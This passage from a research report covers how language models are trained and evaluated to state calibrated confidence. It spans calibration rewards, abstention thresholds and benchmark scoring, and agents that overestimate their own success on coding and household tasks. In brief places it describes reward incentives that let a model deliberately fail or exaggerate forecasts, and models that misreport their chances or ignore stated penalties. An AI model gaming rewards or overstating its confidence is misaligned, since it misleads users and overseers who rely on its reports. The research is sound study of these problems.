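Reinforcement learning can be described as changing how often a model writes responses that it could already write. For a response $z$ with reward $r(z)$, a small update multiplies its probability by a factor roughly proportional to $\exp(\eta\, r(z))$, where $\eta$ is the size of the update. If a confident wrong response earns a lower reward than a hesitant wrong one, it therefore becomes less common relative to the hesitant one.

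Guo and colleagues also looked inside the model at the point where it writes a confidence digit. Right and wrong answers both led to high digits before training, but many wrong answers led to low digits afterwards. They conclude that the original model already held a weak signal about whether its answers were correct, and that training mainly changed how its late layers turned this signal into a number. Lin and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why GPT-3 needed only 50 examples.

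### Broadening the starting point

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each training problem, they sample 50 responses from the model, grade them and find the success rate $s$. The confidence target for a response with correctness label $a$ is

$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}a$$

If 20 of the 50 responses are right, $s$ is 0.4, so the right responses get a target of 70% and the wrong ones get 20%. The average target over all 50 responses is still 40%, the same as the success rate. Using only the success rate would give right and wrong responses to a problem the same target, while using only the grades would make every target 0% or 100%.

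Two further steps prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers selected 349 responses for each of 100 target values. They also trained the model on the confidence in all responses, but on the reasoning and answers in only the correct ones. This second step should avoid the loss of accuracy seen in *Uncertainty Distillation*.

RLCR worked better after CalibSFT, both on maths and on other subjects. On the maths tests, average ECE was 0.086 instead of 0.145, and accuracy was 67.2% instead of 65.3%. On eight other tests, mostly of general knowledge and reading, ECE was 0.182 instead of 0.312. The three most common confidence values now made up 21% of responses on the maths tests. Repeating the RLCR training with three random seeds gave similar results. CalibSFT also helped with Gemma 4 E2B, whose average ECE over six tests fell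 from 0.234 to 0.125.

Neither stage was enough alone. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut ECE on the other subjects from 0.469 to 0.255 but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Reinforcement learning then raised AUROC to 0.713. Even after both stages, calibration error remained large on obscure facts, with an ECE of 0.322 on PopQA, where the model got 21% of the questions right.

Before any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on balanced targets gave a slightly worse Brier score (0.173 against 0.166) and AUROC (0.799 against 0.817) than fine-tuning on the unbalanced responses. Balancing is therefore worthwhile only if the wider range of confidence values helps later. CalibSFT also requires about 1.8 million sampled responses.

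### Other ways to assign the reward

Wang and colleagues tried CalibSFT with four other methods from 2025 and 2026, which differ mainly in how they reward the answer and the confidence:

- Rewarding Doubt first trains the model's answers with RLVR, then trains only its confidence, using a logarithmic score with a limit on the penalty. Because the second stage leaves the answers alone, the model can't improve its score by failing on purpose.
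- DCPO trains answers and confidence at the same time but separates the two training signals, so that a reward for good confidence doesn't also change the reasoning.
- CoCA has the model state its confidence before it answers, as with P(IK), which could save the cost of answering when confidence is low. The prompt that Wang and colleagues print for numerical confidence asks for it last, so their results may say more about CoCA's reward than about this order.
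- C3RL uses a whole number from 0 to 9 as the confidence and adds a reward based on a reference accuracy for each question.

The table shows results for Qwen3 8B, first when training started from the original model and then when it included CalibSFT.

| Method | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 |
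| DCPO | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 |
| CoCA | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.241 → 0.189 |
| C3RL | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.480 → 0.174 |

Without CalibSFT, no method was best on all subjects. DCPO had the lowest ECE on maths but the second highest on other subjects, where Rewarding Doubt and CoCA did better. With CalibSFT, all five methods had an ECE between 0.173 and 0.189 on other subjects, so the starting point seems to have mattered more there than the choice of reward. Adding CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and test. On DROP, a reading test with about 80% accuracy, DCPO's ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.136, although its AUROC improved from 0.59 to 0.76.

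The evidence conflicts on whether to train confidence separately from the answers. Damani and colleagues tried a version of this on HotpotQA by training their RLVR model further with a Brier reward applied only to the analysis and confidence. The model kept its accuracy and had an ECE of 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, Rewarding Doubt ranked maths answers almost as well as RLCR. Damani and colleagues suspect that an RLVR model is a poor starting point because its responses have become too uniform. The later results fit this explanation, since Rewarding Doubt had the highest AUROC of all five methods on maths after CalibSFT had widened the model's range of confidence.

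### Using disagreement between answers as the target

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace the grade of each answer with a smoother target. They sample several answers to a question and turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure how widely the meanings spread, using the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a matrix of similarities between the answers:

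$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and $H$ is 0. Five completely unrelated answers give five eigenvalues of 0.2 and an $H$ of about 1.61. This measure resembles semantic entropy but doesn't require sorting answers into groups, so it can account for answers that are partly similar.

The entropy isn't a probability, so the researchers fit an S-shaped curve that converts it to one, using a separate set of graded answers. This step is called Platt scaling. The model then learns to state the resulting probability that its answer is wrong. If it states $u$ and the target is $\hat u$, its reward is

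$$1 - \max(0.05,\ |u - \hat u|)$$

Scoring the model by the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the target is safer when the target is a probability than when it is a grade of 0 or 1, because the model can't gain by rounding 60% up to 100%. The training leaves the answers unchanged, and afterward the model needs only one response to estimate its uncertainty.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and compared their entropy reward with a Brier reward. On held-out questions from the same two sets, ECE was 0.072 with the entropy reward and 0.157 with the Brier reward. On GSM8K, which was not used in training, ECE was 0.032 with the entropy reward and 0.333 with the Brier reward. Before this training, the model had an ECE of 0.223 on GSM8K when it reasoned step by step, so the Brier reward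 made calibration worse on that dataset.

Damani and colleagues also found little improvement on GSM8K, where ECE was 0.22 before any training and 0.20 after RLCR, although RLCR's average calibration outside HotpotQA was good. In both papers, a Brier reward on factual questions did little or nothing for calibration on school maths.

The entropy reward's advantage is also narrower than the ECE figures suggest, because the two rewards ranked GSM8K answers about equally well (AUROC 0.667 and 0.669) and differed only in the level of confidence. GSM8K was the only test from another subject, so that level may have suited it partly by luck. Because the reward's target is based on agreement between samples, it also teaches a model to state high confidence in any mistake it repeats in every sample.

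### Marking doubt during the reasoning

Guo and colleagues also trained models to write a marker in the middle of their reasoning whenever they were unsure of a fact, because a confidence given at the end of a response can't show which step was weak. A right answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Responses with more than two markers received an extra penalty.

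The marker lowers the reward by 1.5 when the answer is right and raises it by 2 when the answer is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, using the marker increases the expected reward only when $p$ is below about 57%. The marker therefore indicates only whether $p$ is below that threshold, not its value.

Across six sets of factual questions, average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Much of this gain may have come from better formatting, since the share of responses ending with the required answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. The share of wrong answers with a warning marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, so about two in five still had none.

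## When is a stated probability good enough for a high-stakes decision?

The 57% cut-off for Guo and colleagues' doubt marker came from the rewards they chose, but in a real decision the cut-off depends on the consequences of a mistake. A person writing a pub quiz can use an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, but a doctor setting a drug dose probably can't. A probability is more useful than a marker here because each user can compare it with their own cut-off.

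### The threshold follows from the cost of a mistake

Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one costs $L$, and not acting leaves the user at 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, acting gains $p - (1-p)L$ on average. This is positive when $p$ is above $t = L/(1+L)$. Turned round, the penalty that goes with a threshold $t$ is $L = t/(1-t)$, and the average gain becomes

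$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The user should act on an answer only when the probability that it is correct exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much a mistake loses relative to what a right answer gains. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% if a mistake loses 3 times as much as a right answer gains, 90% if it loses 9 times as much, and 99% if it loses 99 times as much. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

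If a right answer gains the user 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the threshold for acting on an answer is 90%. When a model states 95% for each of 100 answers, the user expects 95 to be right and 5 wrong, for a total of 95 − 45 = 50 points, or 0.5 per answer. If only 75 are right, the total is 75 − 225 = −150 points, or −1.5 per answer, whereas ignoring the model would have left the user at 0.

Not acting usually has consequences too, and they change the threshold. Suppose a correct answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, so the threshold is 90% when not acting is worth 0. If the user can pass the case to a specialist, and this is worth 0.5 on average after paying for the specialist's time, acting on the model's answer has to be worth more than 0.5 on average, which raises the threshold to 95%. If no specialist is available and waiting loses 1 on average, as it might for a patient who is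 getting worse, the threshold falls to 80%.

### Which calibration errors matter

A misstated probability changes the user's decision only if it and the real probability $p$ are on opposite sides of the decision threshold $t$. The user then loses $|p-t|/(1-t)$ per case. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with a model's stated confidence as $p$, to measure how much the model loses, by its own estimate, when it answers questions it should have skipped.

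If a user acts only on answers with a stated probability of at least 90%, a model that states 60% for answers that are right 40% of the time is off by 20 points, but the error does no harm because the user wouldn't act at either probability. If the model states 92% for answers that are right 85% of the time, it is off by only 7 points, but the user acts when they shouldn't and loses an average of 0.5 per case. Small errors matter only near the threshold. A large error, such as stating 95% for answers that are right 75% of the time, can cross the threshold from further away and cause a greater loss.

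ECE can miss this because it weights each bin by the number of answers in it, regardless of where the threshold is. The table compares two hypothetical systems that each answer 1,000 questions.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 answers stated at 60% | 40% right | 60% right |
| 200 answers stated at 95% | 95% right | 75% right |
| ECE | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Total result with a threshold of 90% | +100 | −300 |

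System 2 has a quarter of System 1's calibration error, but its user loses 300 while System 1's user gains 100. The Brier scores are almost equal (0.234 for System 1 and 0.238 for System 2), and there is an exact reason why they say so little about this user. Rescale the costs so that acting on a wrong answer costs $t$ and failing to act on a right one costs $1-t$. For a stated confidence $q$, adding up the costs over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives

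$$\int_0^q t\,dt = \frac{q^2}{2} \ \text{ if the answer is wrong}, \qquad \int_q^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-q)^2}{2} \ \text{ if it is right}$$

This is half the Brier score. The Brier score therefore measures a model's average performance across users whose decision thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas a hospital may use only one or two thresholds.

A more direct check is to count how many of the answers above the threshold are right. Thirty answers stated at 95% would usually be enough to reveal System 2's overconfidence, because 7 or 8 of them would be wrong instead of 1 or 2. Higher stakes require much more evidence. With a threshold of 99%, even 100 right answers in a row are weak evidence, since a model that is wrong 2% of the time has a 13% chance of getting all 100 right. It takes about 300 right answers in a row to rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

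### Answering only some of the questions

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers. A higher threshold lowers coverage, but it should raise accuracy on the remaining answers if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones.

The three forecasters from the start of the report show why calibration isn't enough. Each stated probabilities for the same 100 answers, 60 of which were right. A always stated 60%, B stated either 90% or 30%, and C always stated 100%. The table shows the total result for a user who acts only when the stated probability exceeds the threshold.

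| Forecaster | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 20 | −60 | −300 |

Because A and B are calibrated, acting on their probabilities doesn't lead to a loss on average. But A can't identify any answers worth acting on at a 75% threshold, and B can't at 90%. Decisions with higher stakes require a model that is better at recognizing its most reliable answers.

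Moon tested selective prediction on twelve versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. He had each model judge its own answers, used isotonic regression to convert P(True) into a calibrated probability, and kept an answer only if this probability passed the threshold. On 500 trivia questions, the models answered 46% at a threshold of 50%, and 71% of those answers were correct. They answered 17% with 82% accuracy at a threshold of 75%, and 4% with 89% accuracy at a threshold of 90%. At the strictest threshold, answering was therefore only about as good as abstaining.

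The conversion was essential. For OLMo 3 7B, one of the models, a 75% threshold on the raw P(True) gave an average score of −0.89 per question, where never answering scores 0. The average rose to −0.04 with a conversion based on 100 graded questions, +0.02 with 200, and +0.04 with 2,540. A few hundred graded questions can therefore be enough to do slightly better than never answering, if they resemble the questions that come later.

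### Do tests teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* puts much of the blame for overconfident answers on the tests that developers use to compare models. Like RLVR, most of these tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. This scoring matters even when it isn't the training reward, because developers also use test scores to choose their data, methods and final models. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper reviews give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

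*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 successor published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The last two rows of the table apply error penalties to the paper's results.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
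| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to answer every question, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's earlier score was lower because it abstained.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. For a threshold of 90%, the instructions would say that a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Some human exams, including India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, have similar rules. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains will do best under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains under another, but a single model could adapt to any penalty stated in the question. The paper defines "behavioral calibration"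 as answering when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstaining otherwise. Testers can check for it without asking the model for a number.

In February 2026, the *Nature* researchers tested how the proposal would affect developers' incentives by adding a simple safeguard to four leading models. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

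But the safeguard also improved all four scores when the researchers subtracted a point for each error without telling the models. The penalty therefore creates the incentive to be careful even when it isn't stated. The reasons to state it are fairness and letting one model serve users with different thresholds.

The researchers concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. A single penalty also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, even though overstating how much weight a lift can carry does more harm than making up the meaning of an acronym.

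### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Another objection to the proposal is that models may answer regardless of the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100. On hard tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, the models answered almost every question, even when the penalty made it sensible to abstain from most of them. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

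The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold to their stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the scores of all ten models. Gemini 3 Flash's normalized score rose from −0.52 to −0.17, and GPT-5 nano's from −0.69 to almost 0. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. But acting on it wasn't enough, because every score was still below 0, the score a model would get by never answering. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% and had an ECE of 0.50, so many of its wrong answers still passed the threshold.

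Moon used the wording from the *Nature* paper and found that small models responded to the format of the instructions, not to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When he added a line asking for only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model's decision to abstain depends on the risk.

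One possible explanation is that the models couldn't accurately estimate how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon gave them the probability and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The threshold still had little effect on the small models' choices. It did affect the choices of two larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4. But when those two had to assess their own answers, raising the threshold increased abstention by only about three points.

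*I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea outside testing by putting the payoffs in the prompts of models already in use. According to Moon, it found that models respond far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for mistakes. For a test-taker trying to maximize its score, a penalty of 9 and a reward of 0.9 for abstaining lead to the same decisions, so the difference is further evidence that models react to how the rule is worded.

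The four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all still scored below a model that never answers. The contrast with Wang, Zhou and colleagues' results could come from differences in the questions, the models or the wording. *Nature*'s main experiment offered a reward for abstaining, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues stated a penalty for errors.

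This is still consistent with the claim that grading encourages guessing, since models developed for tests that give no credit for abstaining might well fail to abstain when a prompt asks for it. The better test is whether training can teach them to follow a threshold, and the early results are mixed. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of the questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this. But when asked to reply in a few words, both versions answered about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 75%, where they had previously answered very few.

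Moon also cites earlier work in which models that were each trained for a single penalty outperformed an external threshold when penalties were high, while one model trained to take the penalty as input responded to it only weakly. So far, training seems better at making a model cautious than at making it adjust its caution to the stakes. When the stakes vary, it is safer to have a separate program compare the confidence with the threshold, because raising the threshold then can't make the system answer more questions.

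### A good average can fail a particular patient

Suppose a model states a 95% probability for each of 1,000 diagnoses and gets 950 right. It is right about 873 of the 900 adults (97%) and 77 of the 100 children (77%). Suppose also that acting on a correct diagnosis gains 1 unit and acting on a wrong one loses 9, so that acting is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above 90%. Acting on all the diagnoses gains 500 units in total, as expected from the stated probability, but it gains an average of 0.7 per adult and loses an average of 1.3 per child. Replacing 95% with another number can't fix this as long as the same number applies to both groups.

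Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that addresses this problem. Someone chooses a list of groups in advance, such as children, women and patients with kidney disease, and the groups can overlap. The stated probabilities must then be right within every group $G$ on the list, at least approximately:

$$\Pr(a = 1 \mid q = p,\ x \in G) \approx p$$

An algorithm like Zhao and colleagues' for decision calibration can calibrate stated probabilities within each group of patients, by repeatedly correcting the group and confidence level with the largest gap between stated probability and accuracy. A user who acts when the stated probability is above the threshold can then expect to gain on average in each group, not only over all patients.

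The guarantee covers only the listed groups, and it holds only on average within each one. It also needs enough graded cases for every combination of group and confidence level. With 100 children at one level, chance alone would typically shift the observed accuracy by about 4 percentage points. With 20 children, the shift would be about 9 points, which is often more than the distance to the threshold. The guarantee is therefore hard to achieve for rare conditions, which provide the fewest cases.

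Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It provides a set of answers that contains the right one at least, say, 95% of the time, rather than a probability for one answer. One way to build such sets for medical diagnosis is to take a collection of graded cases and look at the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis in each. If that probability was at least 8% in 95% of the cases, the system lists, for each new patient, every diagnosis with a probability of 8% or more. This works even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets longer and less useful.

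This guarantee is also an average across all patients. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for all 900 adults but only 50 of the 100 children and still be right 95% of the time. They also don't show how likely each diagnosis is.

Both guarantees assume that future cases resemble the graded ones. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of an image classifier trained with one hospital's equipment and used at another. They warn that distribution shift often can't be detected, and that the standard assumptions of conformal prediction fail in the applications where people most want reliable estimates of uncertainty. Developers can more easily manage a shift they foresee, because they can collect graded cases from the new setting.

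Moon's results show how much harm a shift to different questions can do. When he fitted the conversion of P(True) on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, another set of factual questions, the models answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than if they had answered none. When he went from PopQA to TriviaQA, the models were too cautious, which deprives the user of some useful answers but causes no mistakes. Band and colleagues' model was overconfident, which is more dangerous, when it moved from trivia to biomedicine.

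### What people do with a stated confidence

Even a reliable probability helps only if people respond to it sensibly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
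| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Stated doubt clearly changes what people do, but they respond more to its presence than to its degree. Someone who is 95% confident could truthfully say "I'm not 100% sure", yet almost nobody relied on an answer introduced that way, though the accompanying "maybe" probably contributed. Chat models often use such phrases. "I'm not sure" appeared 2,338 times in the text that the researchers collected from them, making it one of the most frequent expressions of doubt.

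Conversely, people may rely too readily on answers that sound confident. In the published study that Band and colleagues used, "likely" corresponded to a probability of 75%, which is too low for anyone with a threshold of 90%, but 84% of people relied on an answer introduced as "most likely". Small differences in reliance between phrases may not mean much. The reliance rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so one person's choice could account for a 4-point gap.

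Better wording can bring people's confidence closer to the model's. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who had read the models' explanations. People's ratings were usually less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Choosing the style of explanation to match the model's confidence narrowed both gaps for all three models, though people's calibration error generally remained higher than the model's. The researchers found this improvement by applying the matching rule to results from an experiment with different explanation styles, so it is better evidence of what the rule could achieve than of how people would react to a model that always used it.

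These experiments measured confidence and reliance, but they don't show whether stated probabilities would help a doctor or a lawyer make better decisions. Testing that would require comparing their decisions with and without the probabilities. The comparison would have to count both the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject, because a warning that makes people distrust everything would reduce only the number of wrong answers they accept.

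There is a good argument that professionals could benefit from seeing a model's stated probabilities. Rudner and Toner describe a system that estimates from an eye scan whether a patient has a retinal disease. It would classify both a patient with a 0.1% risk and a patient with a 30% risk as probably healthy, but a doctor who saw the probabilities would be likely to order more tests for the second patient.

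The main worry is that people will stop checking answers with high stated confidence. Suppose a lawyer uses System 2 to find precedents and gets 200 citations at a stated 95%. The overstated confidence does no harm if the lawyer checks every citation anyway, but if the lawyer checks only those below 90%, 50 wrong citations get through instead of the expected 10. A model that states 100% for everything might do less damage, because the lawyer would soon learn to ignore its confidence. System 2 is well calibrated at 60%, where most of its answers are, so users could come to trust it at 95% as well, where it is overconfident.

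Giving each claim its own confidence doesn't remove this danger. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims for short biographies and give a confidence for each. Of the 88 claims they could check, the 83 true ones had an average confidence of 92%, and the five false ones had an average of 83%. One of the false claims had a confidence of at least 90%. Five errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but a reader who trusted every claim above 80% would probably have accepted some of the false ones.

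Hiding the probabilities would not solve the problem, since people may treat answers without them as almost certain, as Band and colleagues' readers did. The *Nature* paper suggests withholding low-confidence answers in many applications, because some users disregard warnings. This protects people from low-confidence mistakes, but not from those stated with high confidence. To catch those, users have to keep checking some of the answers they would otherwise accept. If the lawyer checked a random tenth of the citations that System 2 stated at 95%, about 5 of those 20 would be wrong, instead of the 1 that its stated confidence implies.

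## Can models predict success on long tasks and in judging other models?

People now give language models whole jobs as well as single questions. An AI agent is a model that works through many steps using tools, for example to fix a bug in a program. In one job, an agent had to make search results on Open Library, an online book catalogue, include each book's identifier in Project Runeberg, a digital archive of Nordic literature. The agent had to find the code that handles searches, change it and submit the changes as a patch.

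On a long task, the "answer" is the outcome of the whole job. The correctness label is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and nobody knows it until the work is finished. A user can ask for the probability of success before, during or after the work. Mistakes also carry forward. If an agent misunderstands the search code early on, it will build its later edits on that misunderstanding.

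### Asking before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that require changing an average of 107 lines across four files. A second copy of the same model, which could read the project's files but not run code, estimated the chance of success. This extends P(IK), the probability that a model knows an answer, to the probability that an agent will succeed.

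After the work, the researchers used one prompt to ask the second copy to review the patch, and another to tell it to look for bugs before giving a number.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted after review | Predicted after bug hunt | AUROC before | AUROC after review | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
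| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates barely separated the tasks they solved from the ones they failed. The best Brier score was 0.26, for Claude after a bug hunt. Always stating Claude's actual success rate would have scored 0.20.

In each row, the estimate before the work ranked tasks better than the ordinary review did, although the reviewer had more information. The differences are too small to be conclusive with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. The patch for the Open Library task, which failed, was a sensible-looking one-line change that added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success.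 The bug hunter gave it 25% after noticing that a later function left the identifier out of the results.

The bug hunt doesn't always add information. It lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that failed. It reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, while recalibrating GPT's ordinary reviews reduced it to 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed patches than on working ones, as they should, but neither difference was statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost more than twice as much as an ordinary review.

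Asking several models instead of one didn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The models became less confident as they worked. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17%, which was below its actual success rate, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But confidence fell about as much on tasks the models completed successfully as on tasks they failed, so stopping an agent whenever its confidence dropped would also have stopped much of its successful work.

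### Why confidence in each step isn't enough

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 review and study by Lin and colleagues, shows why asking for a probability at every step and multiplying the results can fail to predict success on the whole task, even if every step's confidence is calibrated.

Suppose the Open Library agent has to make two edits, and each has a 50% chance of being right. If both depend on whether the agent has understood the search code, they succeed or fail together, and the patch works 50% of the time. If the agent only has time to do one edit properly, the patch never works. Multiplying the probabilities gives 25% in both cases, because it assumes the edits succeed or fail independently. It also assumes that a failed step can't be repaired, but a coding agent may go back and fix an earlier edit.

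Lin and colleagues therefore asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models answered HotpotQA questions by searching, with a limit of six steps, and two others did simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, with a limit of 50. Each gap in the table is the average stated confidence minus the success rate of the runs still going at that point.

| Agent and test | Runs that succeeded | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
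|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30 points | +83 points |

Every agent became more overconfident as its run went on, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 estimates. This doesn't necessarily contradict the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues found, because the two studies compare confidence with different success rates. Kaddour and colleagues took estimates at fixed fractions of each run, so every task counted each time and the success rate stayed the same. Lin and colleagues counted steps, so their later estimates came only from runs that were still going, and runs that are going badly tend to last longer. Qwen2.5's confidence didn't reflect the lower chance of success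 in these longer runs. It averaged about 49% at the first step and 45% at the sixth, while the success rate of the runs still going fell from 66% to 13%.

The prompts may also matter. Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of the model look for signs of confusion in the work, while Lin and colleagues had the agent report on itself as it worked.

The number of steps an agent has taken can predict success better than its stated confidence. On ALFWorld, the step count alone had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5 and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for stated confidence. Llama therefore tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where most runs were short, Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step count did. Before relying on an agent's confidence, it is worth checking on the intended tasks whether it adds predictive information beyond the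 step count.

ALFWorld also records which steps move the agent closer to its goal, so the researchers could locate the first mistake. It came about a third of the way through Qwen3.5's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's, and both agents were about 85% confident in that step. In roughly 60% of the runs with a mistake, the agent got back to where it had been before the mistake. But only 10% of Qwen3.5's runs with a mistake and 8% of Llama's succeeded, largely because undoing the mistake used up the remaining steps, so a warning late in the run would not have saved most of them.

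### Scoring a series of forecasts

If an agent gives a new probability at each step, how should someone score the whole series? Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score each forecast against the final outcome and take a weighted average. With $q_t$ for the forecast at step $t$, $a$ for the final label and $S$ for any strictly proper score, the result is

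$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(q_t, a)$$

The weights $w_t$ are positive and fixed in advance. At each step, the expected score is best when the agent reports the actual chance of success given what has happened so far, so the expected total is best only if the agent does this at every step.

By default, earlier forecasts get more weight because there is still time to act on them. With three forecasts, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Suppose the Open Library agent gives forecasts of 70%, 80% and 85%, and its patch fails. Its penalty under the Brier score is 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.33 × 0.64 + 0.17 × 0.72, or about 0.58. If it had detected the problem and given forecasts of 70%, 40% and 25%, its penalty would have been about 0.31.

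Averaging the forecasts before scoring them can reward exaggeration. Suppose an agent honestly states 50% at the start and 80% after it finds the right function. The average is 65%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.183. If the agent says 100% instead of 80%, the average rises to 75% and the expected penalty falls to 0.163.

Raghu and colleagues tested their score on Gemma 4 31B, which mostly stated 90%, 95% or 100% confidence in a test of conversational agents. Recalibration changed AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the average logarithmic score by 5.67. This improvement matters to a user who hands a task to a person whenever confidence drops below 80%. But the recalibrated forecasts scored only 0.008 better than always stating the average success rate, so they contained almost no information about individual tasks.

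Lin and colleagues recommend reporting results by step, because a single total is not enough to tell when in a run the forecasts go wrong. When the team recalibrated Qwen2.5's forecasts on all steps together, ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the overconfidence late in the run hardly changed.

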